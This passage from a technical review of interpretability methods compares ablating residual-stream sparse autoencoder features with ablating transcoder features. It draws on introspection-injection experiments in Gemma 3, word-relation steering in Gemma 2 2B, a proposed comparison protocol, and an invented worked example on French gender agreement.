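No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when the matches between trained features were shuffled, so a lenient test does not explain the agreement. The low share at layer 6 may be partly due to the SAEs there, which had about 552 active features per token, compared with 76 in the DINOv2 SAEs at layer 11.

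Feature splitting accounts for little of the failure. The study also tested whether a weighted combination of features from the second SAE could reproduce each ablation. At layer 11 of DINOv2, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852.

One can usually predict which pairs will pass without running the rest of the model. The squared difference between the two features' contributions at the ablated layer, relative to the size of the original contribution, is

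$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations across all image tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. If the directions match perfectly and the activations are equally large, but $\rho$ is only 0.8, the result is 0.4 and the pair should fail. Predictions from this formula were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Predictions from the features' decoder and encoder directions were wrong for 57 to 86.

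If an ablation has the same effect with another SAE, the result is less likely to depend on chance differences in training, but this doesn't prove that the feature is a unit of the model's own computation. Every run uses the same kind of data and the same training objective, so the same error can appear in every run. Absorption, for instance, results from the sparsity penalty, so it could easily recur across seeds.

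### Recovering directions that researchers already know

Artificial data allow a more direct test because the researcher knows which features affect the output. Sarkar and Deka built a small model with 500 features in 64 dimensions, where 50 of the features affected the output. They trained SAEs at eight widths and found no learned direction close to any of those 50, even when they counted a cosine similarity of 0.3 as close.

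That result would count heavily against SAEs, but there is reason to doubt the test. In 64 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.3 just under 1% of the time, so a dictionary of only 100 random directions should match about half of the 50 known directions by chance. Sarkar and Deka found no matches at any width, which suggests that the test was faulty or had an additional condition they don't describe in their short account. SAEs can recover known directions in simpler cases, such as Chanin and colleagues' four independent features.

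### Sparsity and fidelity compared

The 2024 comparisons left it unclear whether transcoders are less accurate than MLP-output SAEs of equal sparsity. More recent evidence from an image generator slightly favours transcoders. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs with the same architecture and training set-up on the MLPs of FLUX.1, which processes text and image patches in separate streams. They compared the two at three layers in each stream. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar to the SAEs' or modestly lower in all six cases.

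Transcoders may also be somewhat more stable than MLP-output SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two of these SAEs with 262,144 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, again keeping the 64 largest activations. Only 4.8% of the features recurred in the other SAE, compared with about 8% for transcoders of the same size and sparsity. Most of the recurring features matched neurons, as they did in the transcoders. They still think MLP-output SAEs may be a more promising basis for attribution graphs.

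Comparing transcoders with residual SAEs is harder because they reconstruct different vectors, so an SAE can leave a smaller percentage unexplained and still have a much larger error. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the MLP's output has length 10. A residual SAE that leaves 10% of the stream's squared length unexplained has an error of length 32, about three times the length of the MLP's output. A transcoder that leaves 20% of the MLP output's squared length unexplained has an error of length 4.5. Measuring how much each dictionary's output worsens the model's predictions puts both on the same scale, but this favours the transcoder because it replaces only one MLP's output and leaves the rest of the stream intact.

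## Behaviours tested with both methods

Researchers rarely ablate both residual SAE features and transcoder features for the same behaviour. *CRaFT* (2026) comes close for refusal, comparing SAE-feature ablation with a method that chooses features using a cross-layer transcoder. Two other behaviours allow a fuller comparison: a model's report that someone has injected a concept into its activations, and its answers to simple questions about countries and words.

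### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma 3 27B

The injection test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeats it on Gemma 3 27B. To make a vector for "bread", the researchers record the residual stream at the last token of "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. In a prompt, they explain the experiment to the model and ask whether it detects an injected thought. While the model answers, they add four times the vector to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62. A second language model judges the answers.

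Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. It always detected "garlic" and never detected "silk". Detecting an injection is harder to explain than naming the concept. Adding "bread" to a model's activations may well make it produce the word "bread", but the vector for bread contains no information about having been injected. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when its activations differ from what the context would normally produce, perhaps only along certain directions.

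The researchers first looked for the layers responsible for detection without using a dictionary, by replacing the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Doing the same to whole attention layers had little effect, so transcoders were a reasonable choice for the next step.

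The researchers ranked transcoder features by how strongly each one directly pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No", taking its activation into account. The 200 that push most strongly towards "No" are the *gate* features, found mostly in layers 45 to 61. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, fires on text just before an emphatic "no". Its activation is highest without an injection and falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the concept vector.

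Setting each gate at the last token of the prompt to its value from a run without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This edit is called an ablation, but the values from that run were higher, so it restored the gates' contribution instead of removing it.

The experiment thus shows that the model reports an injection only if the injection turns the gates down, but it doesn't show that detection depends on what the gates write. The paper's closest equivalent to removing the gates is its patching experiment, in which the researchers ran the model without an injection but set the gates to their lower values from injected runs. The model then falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

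The fall to 10.1% is also partly expected from the selection rule, because adding back vectors that promote "No" directly lowers the score of "Yes". This direct effect may not explain the whole fall, because detection did not noticeably change when the researchers reset the 200 features with the strongest push towards "Yes" to their control values in the same way. Patching those features into runs without an injection also produced almost no reports. However, the gates may change more between runs than these features do, so comparing the lengths of the two edits would make this a better control.

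To find what turns the gates down, the researchers searched for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose decoder directions point against the gates' encoder vectors. They call these features *evidence carriers*. Some respond to one kind of concept, as a geology feature does to "granite", and others respond to many. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Because an injection raises a carrier's activation, resetting it to its control value does reduce its contribution, so "ablation" has roughly its usual meaning for carriers.

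No small group of carriers had much effect on detection. Resetting about 441,000 carriers reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. That is 7% of the roughly 6.3 million transcoder features in layers 38 to 61, whereas the 200 gates make up about 0.003%. Resetting carriers had a clearer effect on the gates. For six example concepts, resetting all the carriers of the top gate raised its activation from between about 1,700 and 2,300 to between 3,800 and 5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially, while resetting control features with weak attributions barely changed it.

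Normalisation might explain some of the gates' behaviour. The transcoders' input is the residual stream after the normalisation that precedes the MLP, as the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes. A long vector added in any direction makes everything else smaller at that step, so any strong injection would tend to lower the activation of a feature that is active by default. But this can't be the whole explanation, because longer concept vectors were not easier to detect and the pattern is much weaker in the base model, before chat training. If the injected vector's length alone explained the gate's behaviour, resetting the carriers also wouldn't be expected to double the gate's activation.

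Both ablations reduced detection more than naming. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with a claim to have detected something, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. This fell to 46.2% with the gates reset and 38.3% with the carriers reset. One reason is that no MLP wrote the injected vector, so transcoder ablation leaves it in the stream. Later layers can still use an injected "bread" vector to name the concept, even after the ablation removes the MLPs' responses to it.

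### Residual features in the same model

The researchers also used residual SAE features in Gemma 3 27B, but only to calculate attributions. If $s$ is the strength of the injection and $L$ a measure of the answer, such as the score of "Yes" minus that of "No", the effect of a small change in strength splits into

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_{t,f} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{tf}}\,\frac{\partial A_{tf}}{\partial s} + \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t}\,\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial s}$$

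where $A_{tf}$ is the activation of residual SAE feature $f$ at token $t$ in one layer, $r_t$ is the residual stream and $e_t$ the SAE's reconstruction error. The first factor in each product measures how much the answer depends on a feature, and the second how much the feature responds to the injection. A feature needs both to get a high score. The researchers add up these products over the whole range of strengths from zero, since the slopes change along the way.

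The sum covers the whole effect because everything that later layers receive from a given layer passes through the residual stream. Transcoder features at one layer don't cover the whole effect, since the stream also carries information past the MLP. For "bread", the graph starts with food-related residual features at layer 37, along with some that also respond to other concepts, and leads through carriers to the top gate.

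A useful residual SAE ablation has to remove the model's response to the injected concept while leaving the concept itself in place. Ablating the food features at layer 37 would have easily reduced detection, but the result would have been uninformative because the ablation would mostly undo the injection.

### Eleven residual SAE features in Gemma 3 4B

In a separate, much smaller experiment, published as a blog post, a researcher did ablate residual SAE features. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, four concepts and one fixed prompt. The researcher looked for features of a layer-22 SAE that were much more active in trials where the model reported an injection than in trials where it missed one, and found 11, with labels about self-monitoring, emotional experience and hedging.

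When the researcher zeroed all 11 features at the last token and kept the reconstruction error, the detection rate was 75% over 80 trials, compared with 70% without the ablation, a difference well within chance. In a second test, the researcher injected nothing and set the 11 features to their average values from successful detections. The model reported an injection 35% of the time, compared with 48.9% in ordinary runs without an injection. The researcher concludes that the features accompany detection but don't cause it.

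The high rate of false reports weakens that conclusion. If the model reports an injection 48.9% of the time when there is none, only about 21 points of the 70% depend on the injection. With 80 trials, the 75% has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points. The result is good evidence that the 11 features do not account for all 21 points, but they could still account for a few.

Counting reports can also miss an effect on the scores behind them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Ablating one SAE feature selective for a particular name lowered that name's score lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 when it was the right answer, and did almost nothing on other prompts. With 15 such features ablated, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. In the Gemma 3 4B experiment too, the scores of "Yes" and "No" would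 have been more informative than 80 judged answers.

The second test is hard to reconcile with the claim that the features have no causal role. Activating them lowered the rate of reports by 14 points, with a p-value of 0.024. The drop may be a real effect of these features or a general disturbance from a large edit. A control using random features, with edits of the same length, would have helped to distinguish the two.

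### Why the two results don't rank the methods

The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome, so their results don't establish that transcoders succeed where residual SAEs fail.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Transcoder | Residual SAE |
| Injection | Layer 37 of 62 | Layer 20 of 34 |
| Concepts in the ablation test | 100 | 4 |
| Trials per ablation | 1,000 | 80 |
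| Reports without an injection | 0% | 48.9% |
| Selection rule | Gates: push towards "No". Carriers: rise with the injection and suppress gates | More active when the model detects an injection than when it misses one |
| Number ablated | 200 gates or about 441,000 carriers | 11 |
| Layers ablated | Gates: mostly 45–61. Carriers: 38–61 | 22 |
| Baseline value | Activation without an injection | Zero |
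| Detection before and after | Gates: 39.5% and 10.1%. Carriers: 38.6% and 13.8% | 70% and 75% |

The selection rule and the baseline value are enough to explain the contrast. Gates are less active when the model detects an injection, so a search for features that are more active on detected trials would never find them. Even if it had, zeroing them would not have lowered detection. If the researchers had used the Gemma 3 4B procedure on the larger model's transcoders, they would have missed their strongest result.

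The two null results resemble each other. In Gemma 3 27B, features that promote "Yes" had no effect, and small groups of carriers had little effect. The 11 residual features come from only two layers after the injection, where one would expect features similar to carriers. The gates in the larger model start at about 73% of its depth, equivalent to about layer 25 in Gemma 3 4B. Whether the smaller model has gates is unknown.

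Evidence from the larger model also suggests that the relevant content of the stream is spread over many directions. The researchers took the direction that separates the average detected concept from the average undetected one. When they replaced the component of detected concepts along that direction with an undetected concept's, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. Eleven features at one layer and one token position could easily cover too little of the relevant content.

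### An experiment that could compare them

The dictionaries for a proper comparison exist. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders used on Gemma 3 27B have counterparts in the same release, which, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, includes SAEs for every layer of that model. A researcher could keep the prompt, concepts and injection from the gate experiment and proceed as follows:

1. Use half of the concepts to select features and the other half to test them.
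2. At the last token of the prompt, encode the stream just after layer 45 with a residual SAE, the MLP's input with a transcoder and the MLP's output with an MLP-output SAE.
3. Rank the features of all three by the predicted change in the "Yes" minus "No" score, using the same baseline value as in the ablation.
4. Ablate the top 10, 50 and 200 features from each dictionary, once with zero as the baseline value and once with the value from a run without an injection.
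5. Compare each set with random features from the same dictionary whose combined edit has the same length.
6. Measure the scores of "Yes" and "No", the rate of reports with and without an injection, and how often the model can still name the concept.

Measuring whether the model can still name the injected concept is especially important with the residual SAE. If the model can no longer name "bread", the ablation has probably removed the concept itself. If it can still name the concept but no longer reports an injection, the ablation has affected its response to the injection, which is the behaviour being tested.

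The random controls could follow *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which uses 20 random sets for every ablation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) pairs each feature with another that fires on the same prompt at the same position and has a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Removing the selected features changed the score of the expected word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for their partners. For the injection experiment, the paired features' activations would also have to match, because the length of an edit depends on both the activation and the length of the decoder direction.

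Using all three dictionaries would help explain a disagreement between the ablation results. If only the residual SAE ablation lowers detection, the model probably depends on content that layer 45's MLP did not write. If the MLP-output SAE ablation also lowers detection but the transcoder ablation doesn't, the transcoder may have failed to predict the relevant part of the MLP's output.

Differences in training could still produce such a result. Training all three dictionaries with the same architecture and settings, as Mazur and colleagues did for transcoders and MLP-output SAEs, would reduce this problem. Even then, one residual SAE can't represent all residual SAEs, and Cho and colleagues recommend repeating ablation tests whenever the SAE changes.

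### Word relations in Gemma 2 2B

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* comes closer to a direct comparison because it applies residual SAEs and transcoders to the same task in the same model. Its main dictionaries are residual SAEs from Gemma Scope, though the paper just calls them "SAEs". According to the Neuronpedia page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, one of them is on the residual stream after block 12.

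The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to give facts about countries, translate words and change verbs. On each prompt, they collected the five most active features at every token and layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features that fired on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining groups of linked features often corresponded to a *concept*, such as China or "love", or a *relation*, such as "capital of" or "in Spanish".

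Ablating a group of residual SAE features seems to have removed the targeted part of the question and left the rest intact. Gemma gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. With the China group ablated, its most likely answer was "Madrid", at 39%, followed by other European capitals. When the Spanish group was ablated, its most likely answer for the Spanish word for "love" changed from "Amor" to "Love", at 42%.

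Most of the paper's figures are for steering, which combines an ablation with an addition. The researchers zeroed the group for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the group for another. They counted it as a success if the model's answer fitted the amplified group, for example "Abuja" in reply to a question about China's capital.

| Task, with residual SAEs | New concept | New relation | Both |
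|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

An appendix repeats the translation task with transcoders. On some prompts, the researchers could remove nearly all of the most active features without changing the output, so they found causal groups for only seven of the 11 words. Steering from one language to another then succeeded about 27% of the time. The comparable result with residual SAEs, for steering to a new relation in the translation task, was 98%.

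The choice of words doesn't explain this large gap. A 98% success rate over all 11 words allows only about one failure, so residual SAEs must also have done very well on the seven. But the two procedures differed in other ways. For transcoders, the researchers lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7 and kept the features that fire on a lot of text. This produced large, overlapping groups, from which they used only the features unique to each language. They say the method needs refinement for transcoders. They had developed the selection rule on residual SAEs, and Tiwari and colleagues showed that changing the rule can by itself double the effect of an ablation.

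The two methods may also have differed in how they handled the reconstruction error. With residual SAEs, the researchers replaced the stream at each layer with the decoder's output, which discarded the error along with the ablated features. Neuronpedia reports that making this replacement with the layer-12 SAE alone raises the model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05. Discarding the error doesn't seem to have harmed these tasks much. With country groups ablated, for instance, the model still got every verb question right, so the missing error can't account for the specific changes in the answers about China.

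The researchers suspect that part of the relevant information was in the transcoders' error. This would explain the answers that survived ablation only if the ablation left the error in place. In that case, the residual SAE ablation removed both the features and the error, while the transcoder ablation removed only features, so the comparison would be unfair to transcoders.

Even with identical procedures, transcoder ablation would probably have less effect on this task, because attention can copy "Spanish" from the prompt to the answer position without any MLP writing it there.

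The 27% figure alone doesn't measure this difference, because steering can fail either when the ablation leaves too much Spanish in the stream or when the amplified features add too little German. Reporting how far each ablation lowers the probability of the Spanish word before any amplification would separate these two causes.

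## Choosing between the two ablations

The choice between residual SAE ablation and transcoder ablation depends mainly on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Best first test | What doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on a concept at this depth? | Residual SAE ablation | Transcoder ablation, which leaves content from other layers in place |
| Which layer computes the concept? | Per-layer transcoder ablation | Residual SAE ablation at one layer, which removes the content whatever wrote it |
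| How does the concept lead to the output? | Transcoder ablations along a path, with other features measured or held fixed | Residual SAE ablation alone, which gives only the total effect |
| Is removing the concept a workable edit? | Residual SAE ablation, checked on new prompts and unrelated tasks | Transcoder ablation at one layer |

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* similarly recommends residual SAEs for finding features connected to behavioural traits and transcoders on every layer for tracing circuits, but it doesn't report an experiment comparing them.

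Residual SAEs can help narrow down which layer computes a concept. If a feature is inactive after layer 7 and active after layer 8, either attention or the MLP in layer 8 probably wrote it. Ablating the layer-8 transcoder feature tests whether the MLP did. A cross-layer transcoder is a poor choice for this test because one of its early features can represent content that many layers write.

Cross-layer transcoders are more useful than per-layer ones for tracing how a concept leads to the output. On the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

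Showing that a path can change an answer is easier than showing that the answer depends on it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They multiplied the features for Texas by −4 and those for California by 10. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44.1%, to "Sacramento", at 30.3%. This is good evidence that the model can use a state feature to choose a capital. It doesn't show what would happen if the Texas features were only set to zero. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model also has shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

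A workable edit has to keep working as the model generates text, without damaging much else. Hanna and colleagues also gave the model a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport and multiplied a group of Spanish transcoder features by −2 at every position except the first token. The model continued in English, so transcoder edits can work when they cover enough features. But the model also wrote that Jordan played for the Boston Celtics, which he never did. One sample can't show whether the edit caused that mistake, so anyone proposing such an edit would need to compare many continuations with and without it.

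### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher has run both ablations at the same layer and token position, on features that seem to represent the same concept.

| Residual SAE ablation | Transcoder ablation | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The behaviour needs content that this MLP writes, or both edits do general damage | Run matched controls, then check whether the transcoder ablation lowers the residual feature's activation |
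| Effect | No effect | Attention, the embedding or other MLPs supply enough of the content, or the transcoder mispredicted this MLP's write | Ablate the MLP-output SAE feature, then ablate matching transcoder features in several layers together |
| No effect | Effect | The MLP writes something other than what it detects, the MLP was cancelling the content, or the residual SAE has split or absorbed the concept | Check what the transcoder feature writes, then project that direction out of the stream |
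| No effect | No effect | The behaviour doesn't need the concept here, later layers compensate, or attention has already copied the content elsewhere | Check that the features are active, then ablate earlier, at other positions and in groups |

The third outcome usually means the two features represent different content. For example, if the transcoder feature responds to feminine nouns and promotes feminine adjectives, the researcher should repeat the comparison with the residual SAE's feature for feminine adjectives.

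### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A language model completes French sentences such as "La voiture est" ("The car is"), where the next adjective has to agree with the noun in gender. The behaviour $m$ is the log probability of a feminine form, such as "verte", minus that of the masculine form, "vert". It averages 4.0 on a set of feminine nouns. The researcher chooses features using half the nouns and tests them on the other half.

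At each of several layers, the researcher finds the residual SAE feature for feminine nouns, sets it to zero while keeping the reconstruction error, and measures the fall in $m$.

| Ablation after layer | Fall in $m$, ablating at the noun | Fall in $m$, ablating at "est" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 11 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 0 | 3.8 |

The model relies on the noun's gender at the noun until about layer 11. Attention then copies the gender to "est" by layer 14, after which ablating it at the noun is too late to affect the model's output. Ablating after layer 5 has less effect than ablating after layer 8, so something in layers 6 to 8 writes the gender again. The search for the source of the gender should therefore focus on the noun in the first eight layers.

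**Find the writes that supply the content.** Because the stream is a sum, so is the activation of the layer-8 feature while it is active:

$$z = b + e \cdot \text{embedding} + \sum_{l \le 8} e \cdot \text{attn}^{(l)} + \sum_{l \le 8} e \cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $e$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b$ its bias, and $\text{attn}^{(l)}$ and $\text{MLP}^{(l)}$ are the writes at the noun. Suppose the activation is 9, made up as follows:

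| Source | Contribution to $z$ |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the noun | 1.0 |
| MLP, layer 3 | 1.0 |
| Attention, layer 4 | 3.0 |
| MLP, layer 6 | 2.5 |
| MLP, layer 8 | 2.5 |
| Bias | −1.0 |

In each of the three MLP layers, the researcher looks for transcoder features with a large $z_k\,(e \cdot d_k)$, where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $d_k$ is its decoder direction. In this example, a single feature in each layer accounts for that MLP's whole contribution.

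Attention adds 3 units to the feature's activation directly, probably by copying from the article "La". It may also add to it indirectly, if later MLPs respond to its output. To measure both effects together, the researcher replaces the layer-4 attention output at the noun with its average on masculine nouns, where it adds nothing to the feature. The activation falls by 4.5 units, 3 from losing the direct contribution and 1.5 because the layer-6 MLP writes less.

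The researcher then ablates the sources one at a time and together. In the joint runs, the code recomputes each transcoder activation as the model runs so that it doesn't subtract the same content twice.

| What the researcher removes at the noun | Residual feature's activation after layer 8 | Fall in $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Layer-3 transcoder feature | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Layer-6 transcoder feature | 6.5 | 0.5 |
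| Layer-8 transcoder feature | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| All three transcoder features | 3 | 2.1 |
| Layer-4 attention's contribution | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| All three features and attention's contribution | 0 | 3.3 |
| Residual SAE feature after layer 8 | 0 | 3.4 |

Ablating only the layer-8 transcoder feature produces a fall of 0.5 out of 4.0, which a researcher might have called a null result. Ablating all three features together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects (1.3), so the features are partly redundant. Ablating attention as well brings the fall close to that of the residual SAE ablation, so these four sources account for nearly all of the gender information at the noun.

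With all four sources removed, $m$ is 0.7. The researcher then adds 9 units of the residual feature's decoder direction back after layer 8, and $m$ rises to 3.7. The missing gender information therefore explains 3.0 of the 3.3 fall in $m$. If $m$ had risen only to 1.5, most of the fall would have come from something else the edits removed, such as other information in the attention output.

As controls, the researcher repeats the joint ablation with 20 random sets of features, matched for layer, position and the length of the combined edit. The researcher also makes a random change to the attention output, equal in length to the original edit. Suppose $m$ falls by 0.2 on average. The researcher then measures prediction loss on ordinary French text and accuracy on an unrelated task, such as naming capitals.

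As a further control, researchers can repeat the ablation with dictionaries trained from another random seed. When the second SAE splits a feature into several, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* builds a group of up to eight of that SAE's features, adding at each step the one that brings the group's combined contribution closest to the original feature's. Researchers can then ablate that group instead of a single match.

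### Available dictionaries

The combined procedure needs both kinds of dictionary for the same model, which few models have.

| Model | SAEs | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Residual stream, MLP output and attention output, every layer | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | The same three places, every layer | Per-layer |
| Gemma 2 2B | The same three places, every layer | Per-layer and cross-layer |
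| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | Some, though Neuronpedia's list doesn't give their location in the model | Per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None on Neuronpedia's list | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Some, location not given | Cross-layer |

The Gemma 3 dictionaries come from Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues also provide a version of each dictionary fine-tuned for the chat model, which is the better choice for studying chat behaviour. Single-layer dictionaries trained with extra random seeds are available at only four depths in each model, and for only one combination of dictionary size and sparsity.

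Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without skip connections. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuits. Lindsey and colleagues, however, found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not generally improve the resulting graphs, while in Llama 3.2 1B they gave some advantage. Skip connections also complicate ablation experiments, because they carry part of the MLP's output without using any feature, and ablating features can't remove that part. If ablating features in a transcoder with a skip connection has no effect, it's worth repeating the experiment with a transcoder that doesn't have one.

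Newer models have fewer dictionaries available. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but the *circuit-tracer* package page lists no transcoders for either. Researchers studying those models may have to train transcoders themselves or use a test that doesn't require them.

### Tools and costs

The *circuit-tracer* library finds graphs of transcoder features and runs interventions on them. To ablate a feature, the researcher specifies its layer, token position and index, and sets its value to zero. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default but also offer constrained patching and a direct-effects mode. The choice of method can change the result, so a report should state which one was used.

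The library has no built-in residual SAE ablation. But its default version builds on TransformerLens, a widely used library for editing a model's activations, so a researcher can load a residual SAE separately and run both ablations in the same set-up. Gemma 3 requires a different version, based on the NNSight library, which is experimental, slower and less memory-efficient, according to the package page.

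Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for tracing circuits in Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Long prompts need more memory because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. Neuronpedia lets users trace circuits and run interventions on Gemma 2 2B without writing code. It has also added graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that include attention. These could help with the part of a path that transcoders leave out.

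Ablations take little compute once the dictionaries are trained. Testing one feature at 24 layers and two positions takes 48 runs per prompt, plus one unedited run. Training takes most of the compute, especially for cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder for a 34-layer model like Gemma 3 4B needs 595 decoder matrices instead of 34, which helps explain why Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

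Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. They compressed the model's stored activations for that text from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing activations for a billion tokens from a Llama model of this size would take more than 130 TB, and suggest using a smaller buffer that the researcher refills during training.

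Per-layer transcoders and residual SAEs are easier to train because each one is trained independently of the other layers. A researcher interested in one layer can train a residual SAE, an MLP-output SAE and a transcoder there with far less compute than a full suite requires.

### When another test is better

A researcher can find out which layers matter without a dictionary, by replacing the whole output of one attention or MLP layer with its value from a control run. This covers everything the layer writes, including what a transcoder would miss, and it treats attention and MLPs alike. The introspection experiments on Gemma 3 27B began this way and identified the layer-45 MLP before using any transcoder. This method can't separate one concept from another, so it works best as a first step, or when the behaviour seems to depend mainly on attention.

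Whole-layer patching is also a sensible fallback when reconstruction errors dominate the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that errors are often so prevalent that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

If the researcher already knows the concept and has examples with and without it, projecting out a single direction, such as the difference between the two groups' average residual streams, may be the better test. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of resources compared with steering vectors or probes. However, a single direction can miss content that the model spreads over several directions.

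A language model may need several directions to represent a number. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Transcoder graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Ablating one of these features might disrupt the sums it covers without showing how the model adds in general. A researcher who wants to test the helix should therefore remove or rotate the whole subspace that contains it.

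A researcher who wants a practical edit should compare ablation with simpler ways of making the same change, such as a prompt or a steering vector. *AxBench*, a benchmark on Neuronpedia's list, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". That claim is about steering and may not hold for ablation, but an edit that performs worse than a prompt is hard to justify, even if the ablated feature causes the behaviour.
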